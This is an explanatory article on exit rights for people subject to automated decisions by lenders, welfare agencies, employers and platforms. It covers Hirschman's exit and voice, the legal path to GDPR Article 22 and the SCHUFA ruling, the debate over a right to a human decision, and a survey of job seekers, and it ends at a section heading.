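# Exit rights for people subject to decisions by AI systems

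## What an exit from an AI decision is

An exit right is a person's legal or contractual entitlement to get out of a decision that an AI system makes about them. That person, the decision subject, may leave the organisation that uses the system, ask for a human to decide instead, or ask a human to reconsider the system's decision. The decision subject need not be the system's user or even the organisation's customer, and the value of an exit depends a good deal on who they are.

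*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a typical automated decision, in which a bank's scoring model refuses an online loan application within minutes. For the applicant, an exit can mean applying to another bank or getting a loan officer to read the file. If a welfare agency's software refuses or stops a claimant's benefit, the claimant has no other agency to go to. Leaving would mean giving up the money, so the only useful exit is to have a human in the same agency make the decision.

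A job applicant who fails an automated aptitude test can apply to other employers, but if the applicant wanted this job, an exit that preserves the chance of getting it has to send the application to a recruiter. When fraud software deactivates a ride-hailing driver's account, the driver can sign up with a rival platform, though probably without the ratings built up on the first. Freedom to leave the first platform is not much of a remedy, because the platform has already ended the relationship. The driver needs a person who can restore the account.

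### From data to outcome

A decision about a person is solely automated if no human weighs the outcome in a way that could change it. Looser definitions are common. *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), by the law firm Covington, describes automated decision-making as deciding by automated means "without human involvement". Read literally, that would exclude any process in which an employee clicks "confirm". The harder cases are those in Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, where a system prepares the decision and a human merely carries it out. If a caseworker signs every refusal the software proposes, and has neither the time nor the authority to do otherwise, the benefit claimant is in the same position as if nobody had signed.

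Most such decisions involve profiling, which means using data to give a person a score or category. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that most European states belong to, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for instance to analyse or predict work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or movements. It defines a profile as a set of data that characterises a category of individuals and that someone intends to apply to an individual. A system that profiles a loan applicant therefore judges them by what happened to other people with similar records.

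The process turns data into a score, then compares the score with a threshold to decide the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank holds data *x* on an applicant's income, existing debts and payment history. A model uses *x* to calculate a score *s(x)*, here an estimated 7% chance of default. The bank refuses applicants whose score is above a threshold *t* of 5%, so it refuses this one.

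The data may be wrong, for example by listing a debt that the applicant has repaid. The score may be accurate for the applicant's category but wrong for the applicant, who may have a guarantor that the model has no field for. Either error can cause a wrongful refusal, in which the bank turns down someone who met its standard. The threshold, by contrast, is a choice about how much risk to accept, and at 8% the same applicant would get the loan. A human who may correct the data but must accept the score can fix only the first kind of error.

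Different organisations may also carry out the steps. A credit bureau often computes the score, and the bank only sets the threshold. An applicant who leaves for a second bank that buys the same score escapes only the first bank's threshold.

### Three exits and what they cost

The three exits differ mainly in when a person uses them and in who pays.

| Exit | What the person does | When | Cost to the person | Cost to the organisation |
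|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Ends or refuses the relationship, usually by going to another organisation | Before or after the decision | Searching, applying again, losing any history that does not transfer; where there is no alternative, losing the service itself | Lost business, or nothing if it had already turned the person away |
| Opt-out | Stays, but asks for a human to make the decision | Before the decision | Usually a longer wait, and a quick approval forgone if the system would have said yes | Staff time for every request, including those the system would have handled correctly |
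| Human review | Stays, and asks a person with power to change the decision to reconsider it | After the decision | Time, evidence, and living with the refusal in the meantime | Staff time for the contested cases only |

Leaving puts nearly all the burden on the decision subject. It is also the least expensive exit for an organisation to offer. For example, a bank loses nothing by telling a refused applicant to try elsewhere. The other two exits cost the organisation money, and most disputes about exit rights concern them.

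A person can opt out only if they know beforehand that a system is going to decide. Asking for a review requires less knowledge, because people notice when they are refused. According to an official report on Vie publique, the French government's public information site, complaints about algorithms remain few, and complainants contest the result more than the process because the automation is not directly visible to them. A job applicant who receives a rejection email may never suspect that no recruiter opened the application. The applicant could still ask for a review, but would have had no reason to opt out.

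Timing also changes what the human sees. A loan officer who takes the case after an opt-out may start from the file alone, while a reviewer also sees that the application was refused. The delay harms some people more than others. A three-week review is a nuisance to someone borrowing for a car but may mean missed rent for a benefit claimant.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms "exit" and "voice" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He assumed that any firm, association or state will at some point let its performance slip, often for reasons its managers could fix if they noticed. Managers find out through exit when customers stop buying or members quit, and revenue or membership falls. They find out through voice when people complain to them or to anyone with authority over them. Economists, who focused on competition, had mostly studied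 exit, and Hirschman wanted them to take voice seriously as well.

Hirschman's later article *Exit, Voice, and the State* distinguishes exit from voice by whether the dissatisfied person stays. A person who exits takes their business elsewhere, whereas one who uses voice complains "while continuing as a member or customer", in the hope of improving matters.

By that test, human review is at least partly voice, because the claimant who asks for a review stays with the agency and argues with it. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists the right to human intervention alongside rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Review still counts as an exit because the person leaves the automated process. An organisation may ignore an ordinary complaint, but an entitlement to review obliges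 someone to look at the case again. An opt-out is closer to exit, since the person leaves the automated route without having to argue that anything was wrong with it.

The classification has practical consequences because voice takes work. Hirschman, looking back on the book, recalled treating voice as demanding time, effort and sometimes money, and exit as generally free of such burdens unless loyalty was present. His account of voice fits a claimant gathering documents for a review, but his account of exit fits a shopper changing brands much better than a driver leaving a platform, let alone a claimant leaving the welfare system.

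In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty delays exit. A member who feels attached to an organisation stays for a while after its performance drops, and in that time has a reason to speak up. But not everyone who stays is attached. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, a formal treatment of the same ideas, the people who look loyal are powerless to do anything else. An agency would therefore be wrong to assume that its claimants are satisfied because none of them leave.

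Exit works as a signal only if some customers are alert enough to leave when quality falls, others stay and so give the managers time and money to recover, and the managers care about the loss. The last condition failed in Hirschman's best-known example, the Nigerian railways. They performed badly even on traffic that should have suited them, such as groundnuts travelling some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. Shippers moved to lorries, but this did not force the railways to improve, as the usual view of competition would predict, because the managers could draw on public funds and the lost revenue did not alarm them. The shippers who left were also the ones who cared most about service and would have complained the loudest if they had had to use the trains. Hirschman concluded that exit was ineffective while voice, meaning complaint, was "fatally weakened" by their departure.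 The railways might therefore have faced more pressure to improve as a monopoly.

Easy exit can therefore weaken voice. The example shows that this is to be expected when departures do the managers little harm and the people who leave are those who would otherwise have pressed for change. Both conditions are plausible for automated decisions. If a bank's model underrates self-employed applicants, those with good accountants and time to shop around get their loans elsewhere. The bank hears from few of them, and the applicants who remain are those least able to show that the score was wrong.

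Hirschman wrote about customers and members, whose departure an organisation such as the railways would at least register as a loss. A refused applicant for a loan or job was never a customer or employee. When such applicants go elsewhere, the organisation also can't tell from their departure whether it was wrong to refuse them, because correctly refused applicants leave too. I would therefore not rely on departures alone to show a lender that its model is faulty.

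None of this justifies trapping people so that they complain. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of Hirschman half a century on, holds that leaders respond to dissatisfaction when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. If that is right, the worst arrangement is an exit that the most capable people can use but that is too difficult for enough others to follow and make leaders respond.

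### The legal idea before the GDPR

The law on automated decisions is older than the systems it now governs. It began with a scandal in France in early 1974, when the public learned of SAFARI, a government project to use a single identifier across all public registers and files. The *Rapport Tricot* (1975), an official report that helped prepare the legislation, describes the sharp press and public reaction to the project and to plans for large data banks. The scandal led to the data protection law of January 1978.

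Automated decisions were a side issue in that debate, and mostly a hypothetical one. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) traces the lawmakers' reasons through the parliamentary papers. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they admitted that human decisions are fallible too. They also worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". This last worry is mainly about officials, who no longer have to defend an answer if they can attribute it to a computer.

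The government's 1976 draft barred only courts and public administration from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed human behaviour. Parliament changed the rule in three ways in the final text (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés*, 1977). It extended the rule to private decisions, including those of banks and employers. It dropped the word "sole" for courts, so that a judge could not use an automated profile even as one basis among several. And it limited the whole rule to processing that gives a definition of the person's "profile or personality". Short accounts of the law, including Rijo's, mention only courts and only decisions based solely on automation, so they leave out the private sector and the stricter rule for judges.

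The same statute gave people a form of voice. Article 3 let anyone learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Article 26 added a right to object, for legitimate reasons, to the processing of one's data. Public bodies could exclude this right for particular systems by regulation, so in 1978 the right to withdraw was already weakest where the state held the data.

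Few countries followed at first. The Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 left the subject out. In 1990, the European Commission proposed a right, with no exceptions, not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed a person's conduct solely by automatic profiling. According to Djeffal, the Commission argued that deciding on the basis of someone's "data shadow" alone would deprive that person of any influence over powerful institutions. It later added a concern that human decision-makers might give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective.

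The exceptions came in during negotiation. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which every member state had to write into national law, kept the right for decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects, and named work performance, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples of what a system might evaluate. But it allowed automated decisions where a law authorised them and protected the person's interests. It also allowed them in connection with a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if there were suitable safeguards. A lender could therefore refuse a loan automatically if it had suitable safeguards in place. The only example the directive gave of a safeguard was "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view", and it did not mention a human reviewer.

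The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. During its drafting, the European Parliament had wanted a much stricter rule, under which profiling with significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment with an explanation. That would have involved a human in the decision from the start. The compromise that became Article 22 dropped "predominantly" and kept a list of exceptions. However, it added a right to obtain human intervention in automated decisions based on a contract or consent, which the directive had lacked.

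## Deciding whether a person is owed an exit

The worries that led lawmakers to these rules support different kinds of exit. A claimant whose file contains a mistake needs someone to review it, while a driver who depends on one platform needs another platform to go to. Four arguments make up most of the case for an exit right, and each relies on a premise that is true for some decisions but not others.

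### Correcting errors

The most familiar argument is about mistakes:

1. A person who meets the standard for a loan, benefit or job has a claim to have a refusal put right if it does them serious harm.
2. Every system refuses some such people, and nobody can pick them all out in advance.
3. A human who hears from refused people will correct more errors than they introduce.
4. So the organisation owes a refused person human review.

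*A Right to a Human Decision*, by the law professor Aziz Huq (2020), is the fullest case against such a right, but it starts with an example that seems to prove the need for one. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check using data from the web flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into the result.

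The premise that humans correct more than they spoil is the weak one, and simple arithmetic shows what it requires. Let *W* be the number of wrongful refusals and *R* the number of correct ones. Shares *a* and *b* of these two groups ask for review. The reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrongful refusals and a share *f* of the correct ones. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

*W × a × c > R × b × f*.

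In a hypothetical case, a system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer overturns 70% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the correct ones they see. If a fifth of each group asks for review, the reviewer fixes 14 errors and introduces 18. If 60% of the wrongly refused ask and only 10% of the correctly refused do, the reviewer fixes 42 errors and introduces 9. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second, more of the people who ask were wrongly refused.

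This count gives both kinds of error equal weight, but they are seldom equally harmful. In the unfavourable case, review is still worth having if a wrongful refusal does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a wrongful approval (18 divided by 14). That is easy to believe when the person refused is a claimant who can't pay the rent, but harder to believe when they wanted a loan for a second car.

### Freedom from unchecked power

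Another argument for an exit applies even if the system makes no mistakes. It comes from republican political theory, which defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody holds arbitrary power over you. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, give the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives permission, so nobody interferes with her, but she is still unfree because he could have refused. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, interference must be "robustly" absent, meaning absent however friendly or hostile the other party is. A driver whose platform could deactivate her without explanation is in a similar position, even if it never does.

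1. A person is unfree if an organisation can damage their important interests at will, even if it treats them well.
2. An organisation that decides by an automated system and answers to nobody for the results has this power over people who depend on it.
3. People who can afford to leave depend on it less.
4. So they should have a real chance to leave.

In *Exit Left*, the political theorist Robert Taylor recommends exit as the answer to abusive spouses, tyrannical bosses and corrupt politicians. Taylor considers permission to leave insufficient and also wants competitive markets and public help with the information and money that leaving requires. Taylor's earlier article, *Market Freedom as Antipower*, argues that competition restrains market power and, in the limit, eliminates it.

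Other republicans doubt that markets can do so much. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* argues that workers are dominated if they lack a reasonable alternative in the labour market as a whole, even if they can quit any one employer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that exit is viable for only a small minority of workers. The dispute is partly about remedies. According to *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*, Pettit and Frank Lovett think free exchange is enough if regulation stays in place and a basic income lets employees quit. Their critics want workers to have a say inside the firm.

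Competition also does little to help a loan applicant if every lender buys the same score. A benefit claimant cannot go elsewhere, so the argument has to support a check inside the agency.

A right to contest a decision before someone who can overturn it and must justify their answer would reduce an agency's arbitrary power over a claimant. Having a human make the original decision would not necessarily do so, because a caseworker with wide discretion and a grudge has more arbitrary power than a published formula does.

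### Being judged as an individual

A third argument concerns people whom a generally good rule does not fit. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, call them exceptions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every rule learned from data has exceptions, who are exceptions through no fault of their own.
2. Accuracy is an average over many people, so high accuracy does not show that the rule fits this person.
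3. Before inflicting harm, a decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and more care the greater the harm.
4. So when the possible harm is serious, the decision-maker must presume that the person is an exception until it has good enough grounds to think otherwise.

Whether the grounds are good enough depends on how much harm the decision could do, how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, and how uncertain the result remains. Adding information does not always help. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical rule that compares each patient with similar past patients. If the rule also uses the patient's height and weight for every year of life, fewer past patients will be similar, leaving less evidence for the decision. Some uncertainty is also irreducible because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet, such as whom a student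 will befriend at university after being admitted.

The idea has a precedent in criminal law. In 1976 the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender's character and record before imposing such a severe punishment.

The right does not depend on proving a mistake. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that recommends sentences by flipping a coin. The rule will be correct for some defendants, but using it wrongs them too, because nobody should use a coin flip to sentence anyone. An organisation that takes all the care the stakes demand does not violate the right, even if it gets a case wrong.

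It is less clear what the organisation has to be certain of. For example, the bank refuses the loan applicant with an estimated 7% chance of default because its threshold is 5%. Of 100 such applicants, about 93 would repay. If the bank had to be confident that this applicant would default, it could refuse hardly anyone. The right is workable if the bank only has to be confident that 7% is a sound estimate for this applicant, on the grounds that the record is correct and the model has learned from enough similar people. Cen and Raghavan want even irreducible uncertainty to count against harmful decisions, which favours the stricter reading. But they also let the organisation defend itself by showing that it could not have decided differently without significant expense or disproportionate harm to others. The challenger can then win by proposing a procedure that avoids both.

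Again, this is not quite a right to a human, because a model could satisfy it by refusing loans only when its confidence is high enough and passing doubtful files to a loan officer. Cen and Raghavan thought humans were better at considering unexpected facts, such as a defendant having dependents, because most data-driven rules accept only a fixed set of inputs. An ordinary credit score still has that limit, but a language model can read an applicant's letter.

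The burden of proof is the more durable part of the proposal. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis in 2013 after consulting a risk score. He challenged the use of the scoring tool, whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could have checked and disputed the information used to produce the score. Cen and Raghavan's proposal would instead have required the authorities to show that the tool was suitable for judging him.

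### Respect for the person judged

The last argument concerns how an organisation treats a person, whatever it decides:

1. To impose a serious burden on someone without hearing them is to treat them as an object, even if the decision is correct.
2. Hearing someone requires the ability to respond to their reasons and to answer for the result.
3. An automated system lacks this ability.
4. So the organisation owes the person a hearing by a human.

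Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. They also argue that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant would be a good colleague might end up measuring how closely the applicant resembles past employees who stayed for two years.

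An argument based on what machines cannot do can weaken as machines improve. A language model can already talk with a claimant, ask about their circumstances and revise a recommendation based on the answers. But it still cannot take responsibility for the result as an official can, who may have to defend it to a superior or a court and face the consequences if it was indefensible. The argument is therefore stronger if it rests on responsibility, as the French lawmakers' worry about a "flight from responsibility" did. On that basis, a named person must take responsibility for the decision but need not have made it from scratch.

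### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq finds that none of these kinds of argument justifies a general right to a human decision. The analysis covers state decisions that are numerous, depend on a prediction and have plenty of past data, such as bail or welfare decisions. Huq would not use machines for moral judgments or for tasks where there is nothing suitable to measure, but sees no reason to add a right to opt out where a machine is appropriate.

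Huq argues that nobody has a right to a correct decision in every case. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and so accept that they will convict some innocent people. Huq instead judges accuracy by how often the whole system errs, and humans generally make worse predictions than algorithms. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which using an algorithm to guide release decisions could have cut reoffending among those released from 20% to 10%. In other studies, probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate.

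Huq's largest example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm on paper, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. The discretion that was supposed to make sentences fit the offender brought back human inconsistency and bias.

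Huq also objects to limiting review to people who lose. Not everyone who appeals will be like Catherine Taylor. Some will be "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the system refused correctly but who persuade the reviewer to reverse the decision. Money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who object to their children's deservedly low grades and win false corrections, so that the total number of errors rises, as in the unfavourable case in the arithmetic above.

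Huq adds that a new reason cannot matter where the law already specifies which facts count. And if the model lacks an input it should have, the better remedy is to add it for everyone.

Huq is also unpersuaded by appeals to dignity. A claimant who goes before a human may face a hurried stranger who airs their failings and dislikes them. An impersonal system might spare welfare recipients some of the stigma. The wish for a human decision-maker could also be a taste that the next generation won't share.

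Huq argues that the state need not always judge people as individuals. It routinely acts on evidence about populations, for example when it makes everyone wear a seat belt, and Huq thinks it may do the same when it predicts. Huq makes a partial exception for blame. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at it and someone who only knows the odds may both believe the screen is blue, but only the one who looks would have noticed if it were not. A penalty based on the odds alone likewise falls on people whatever they did, so it cannot deter. Huq regards this as a problem for the state, which wants to deter, and not as a ground for the individual to object. But the individual seems to have a ground too, since a driver whom a platform accuses of fraud because her trips resemble those of fraudsters can fairly complain that honesty would not have protected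 her.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one, and people could enforce it in court. Under his proposal, the decision tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses the proposal as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

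The word "calibrated" needs care. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, among people who receive a score of *p*, a share *p* turn out to have the outcome:

*P(default | s(x) = p) = p*.

Calibration is a weak guarantee. If 6% of all applicants default, a model that gives every applicant a score of 6% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Huq evidently means something more demanding, but leaves the details to later work. Cen and Raghavan mention multicalibration, a stricter test that checks calibration within many overlapping groups.

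### Cost and the people who stay

A human route also costs money. Huq quotes Judge Henry Friendly's observation that each extra safeguard uses limited resources, and that at some point its cost substantially outweighs its benefit. An agency with a fixed number of caseworkers must take people off other work to staff reviews, so new claimants may wait longer for a first decision.

Opt-outs can harm others more directly when the number of places is fixed. Imagine 1,000 applicants for 50 interviews, each with an average chance of 5%. If 100 of them opt out and a lenient recruiter picks 10 of those, 40 places remain for the other 900, whose average chance falls to 4.4%. They lose out without having done anything, and may not know the other route existed. The employer can avoid this by applying the same standard on both routes, but then applicants who opt out get a different judge and no promise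 of better odds. When places are unlimited, as with a benefit the law grants to everyone who qualifies, one claimant's success doesn't take a place from another, though it still costs public money.

Hirschman worried that the people who leave are the ones who would have complained most effectively. This worry applies to an opt-out if the agency stops trying to improve the automated route once the most articulate claimants have left it.

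### Replies to the objections

Most of the evidence on overrides concerns prediction, but Catherine Taylor needed someone to correct a factual error. A probation officer who overrides a risk score replaces one prediction with another, while a claimant who shows that the income on file belongs to someone else is asking the agency to correct a fact. People who forecast poorly can still check a payslip. This also answers the point about fixed legal criteria, because the agency can have the facts wrong even when the law specifies which facts count.

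Average error rates also don't show whether the same people are wrongly rejected again and again. Cen and Raghavan point out that a popular hiring algorithm that underrates someone may do so at every employer that uses it, whereas human recruiters make more varied mistakes. Suppose that recruiters wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, each independently of the others, while a shared algorithm wrongly rejects only 10%. A qualified person who applies to five employers has about a 0.2% chance (0.3 to the fifth power) of being rejected by all five recruiters, but a 10% chance of being rejected by the algorithm at all five. Real recruiters share prejudices, so the true gap is smaller, but a more accurate system can still leave more qualified people rejected everywhere they apply.

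Huq prefers fixing the system to fixing individual cases, but this leaves people who have already been harmed waiting for a remedy. A better background check a year later would not have helped Catherine Taylor get housing when she needed it. Criminal courts may tolerate some wrongful convictions, but they also allow appeals. Huq also accepts that reviewing individual cases may help find faults in the system. If wealthier people make more use of review, an agency can make review easier to obtain or start it without a request from the claimant.

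These replies don't justify a general right to have a human make the prediction, and Huq's case against that right is strong. They do support a narrower right to have a competent human check the facts, consider what the system left out and change the result. But Solove and Matsumi say that humans often review algorithmic output badly, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises the widespread reliance on such oversight. Huq's alternative is also limited, because the analysis is confined to the state. It would cover benefit claimants, but not directly people subject to decisions by banks, private employers or platforms.

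### What job seekers say they want

Huq's suggestion that the wish for a human may be a matter of taste is partly an empirical claim. One way to examine it is to ask whether people want human involvement only because it corrects errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) studied this question in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, using a sample of 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each respondent saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose from each pair the one they would rather be evaluated by.

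The systems differed in six randomly assigned features. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four features were each either present or absent: an explanation, an opt-out to a human from the start, an appeal to a human after rejection, and an independent bias audit. Because the features varied independently, Wang and colleagues could estimate how much each one changed the probability that respondents chose a system, averaged over the others.

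| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Appeal to a human | +0.156 |
| Opt-out to a human from the start | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

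Putting a human in charge mattered about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. The opt-out raised the probability of choice by about 13 percentage points, almost twice as much as the audit.

People valued an appeal about the same whether the error rate was 10% or 30%. If they valued it because it corrects errors, it should have been worth more at the higher rate. The effect of an appeal changed by 0.001 between the two rates, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.022, and the effect of the opt-out changed by 0.005. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues had set 0.05 as the largest change they would treat as negligible, and both confidence intervals fell well inside that limit.

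A rough calculation shows how far this is from what error correction predicts. If respondents expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, it would save a qualified applicant 5 percentage points of risk at the low error rate and 15 at the high one. Each point was worth about 0.014 in the choices, so the value of the appeal should have risen by about 0.14 between the two rates. For the rise to be no larger than the top of the confidence interval, respondents would have to expect an appeal to reverse at most about 8% of wrongful rejections. Error correction would then explain only about 0.01 of the 0.150 that the appeal was worth at the low error rate.

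When the system wrongly rejected 10% or 20% of qualified applicants, involving a human added nearly 0.29 to the probability of choice, but at 30% it added only 0.239. The estimated drop of 0.046 is just within the 0.05 limit for a negligible change, but its confidence interval reaches 0.067, so Wang and colleagues could not rule out a change above that limit. If people valued human involvement because it corrects errors, its effect would be expected to grow with the error rate rather than shrink. However, the drop was not significant in an alternative statistical model, so it is weak evidence against that explanation.

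Respect is only one possible explanation for the steady value of appeals and opt-outs. Respondents were not told how well an appeal worked. As the error rate rose, they may have trusted appeals less, assuming that an employer who was careless with its AI would also be careless with appeals, and this could have offset the greater need for one. They also gave nearly full credit to a human who decides only after the AI has screened applications, although that human never sees the ones the AI rejects, so people may want a human involved without noticing when that human cannot help them.

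Stated choices are limited evidence of behaviour. Nobody's application was at stake, respondents could not reject both systems, and the exits required nothing of them, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. The respondents came from an online research panel and do not represent all job seekers. A minority with strong views can also move an average effect, so it does not necessarily show what most respondents preferred.

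It is harder to establish what people are owed than what they want. Most passengers would choose a first-class seat, but no airline owes them one. Conversely, Rubel and colleagues point out that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive conditions, so a claimant who has stopped expecting a hearing may still have a right to one. Deriving an entitlement from the experiment requires a further moral premise, for example that institutions should not impose serious burdens through procedures that the people affected have good reason to reject.

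Given such a premise, the results weaken the idea that an employer can compensate applicants for losing the option of a human decision just by making fewer errors. They don't refute Huq's prediction that the preference will fade, because they measure it at only one point in time. They also don't show whether a human would decide better, or what people want when they have nowhere else to apply.

### A test in five questions

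The arguments and objections suggest five things to find out before deciding whether an organisation owes someone an exit, and of what kind.

| Question | How the answer matters |
|---|---|
| **Stakes:** what would a wrongful refusal cost this person? | If little, freedom to leave is enough |
| **Reversibility:** could a later correction restore what they lost? | If not, a human must step in before the decision takes effect |
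| **Error rate:** how often is a refusal wrong, and could a human with better information tell? | The more often, the stronger the claim to review; if nobody has measured it, the organisation should bear the doubt |
| **Alternatives:** can the person get something equivalent, at a bearable cost, from an organisation that does not use the same data, score or vendor? | If so, leaving may be enough |
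| **Effect on others:** who loses if the human route is slower or more lenient? | Serious losses justify limits, such as a common standard on both routes or a requirement of new evidence |

The test is a guide to judgment, so a bad answer to one question can outweigh good answers to others. The question about the error rate is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose that 50 of a platform's 10,000 drivers commit fraud. Its software deactivates the accounts of 45 of them and of 1% of the honest drivers, or about 100 people. The software is right about 99% of all drivers, but more than two-thirds of the accounts it deactivates belong to honest ones, and the second figure is the relevant one for someone who has already lost their account.

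The benefit claimant has the strongest claim. The money may pay for rent and food, and the claimant cannot get it from another agency. A back payment does not undo an eviction. A caseworker can check for wrong or outdated records. Reviews take staff time and may delay other claims, which is a reason to focus them on disputed facts and circumstances missing from the record. If the agency proposes to stop a benefit that someone already receives, it owes them a human decision before the payments end.

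The **ride-hailing driver** has nearly as strong a claim. When the platform deactivates her account, she loses her living and stands accused of fraud. A rival platform is only a partial alternative if she can't take her ratings with her. Passengers and the platform have an interest in removing fraudsters quickly, so the platform may suspend an account while it investigates. But it owes her a prompt review by a person who looks at what she did on the trips in question and can restore the account. Letting drivers opt out of fraud detection would defeat its purpose, and none of the four arguments requires it.

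Whether a **loan applicant** is owed an exit depends on the loan and the market. Someone seeking a car loan who can apply to several lenders that assess risk differently can reasonably go elsewhere. If the lenders share a score, or if the applicant would lose a home because of the refusal, the bank owes a review by someone with the authority to question the score as well as the data. The bank need not lower its threshold, because a lenient reviewer could approve loans that fail, which would hurt the borrowers and might raise prices for others.

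The job applicant is the hardest case. A single rejection usually matters less than losing a benefit or a livelihood, and other employers exist. But the employer soon fills the post, after which a successful appeal gains the applicant little, and every place given to one applicant is lost to another. An applicant who simply prefers a human recruiter has a weak claim to an opt-out, and something like Huq's well-calibrated system, extended to private employers, would serve the whole pool better. The claim is much stronger for an applicant with a specific reason to think the test misjudges people like them, and the employer should hear that reason while the vacancy is still open. It is also stronger if most employers in the trade use the same vendor's test, because someone it misjudges once may then be unable to get an interview anywhere.

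## Applying Article 22 of the GDPR

The five questions above help to decide what an organisation ought to offer. In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR fixes much of what it must offer, and applying it means working through a different set of questions in order:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does it rest solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or affect them about as seriously?
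4. If so, does an exception allow it: a contract, a law, or the person's explicit consent?
5. Which safeguards come with that exception?
6. Does the decision use sensitive data?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does, including the rights to see one's data and have errors corrected. If the answer to the fourth is no, the organisation may not make the decision this way.

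The loan applicant's case is a useful test because it involves two organisations. Assume that a credit bureau calculates the 7% chance of default and sends it to the bank, whose software compares it with the 5% threshold and sends a refusal. The bureau and the bank are both "controllers", the GDPR's term for organisations that decide why and how they process personal data.

### Who makes the decision

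In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU rejected credit bureaus' argument that they only supply a number and that the lender decides. The case, C-634/21, is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. Citing trade secrecy, it would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, and it added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

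The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If the law treated only the lender as making a decision, the credit bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated it. The Court of Justice closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation. A bureau that automatically calculates how likely someone is to meet payment commitments makes an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

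For Article 22 to apply under the ruling, the bureau's calculation has to be solely automated, which it nearly always is, and the lender's behaviour has to show that the calculation has serious effects. Article 22 therefore still covers the bureau if a bank's loan officer signs the refusals but almost always follows the score. The Court did not say how closely the lender has to follow it. If a bank receives 1,000 applications with scores on the wrong side of its threshold and refuses 970, the case looks like the German one. If its loan officers read the files and approve 400, the bureau has a good argument that its score is only one input. The bureau may not know how lenders use its scores unless they report it.

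In the example, the bank's software refuses everyone above 5%. The bureau and the bank each make an automated decision, and the applicant has rights against both.

Courts soon used the same reasoning outside credit. Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to the public employment service, whose software estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups. The result depended on how far the estimate determined counsellors' later decisions. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reviews cases from several sectors and goes further, arguing that a series of automated steps, each too small to count by itself, can fall under Article 22 if together they affect someone's livelihood, credit or benefits.

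### When a human is involved

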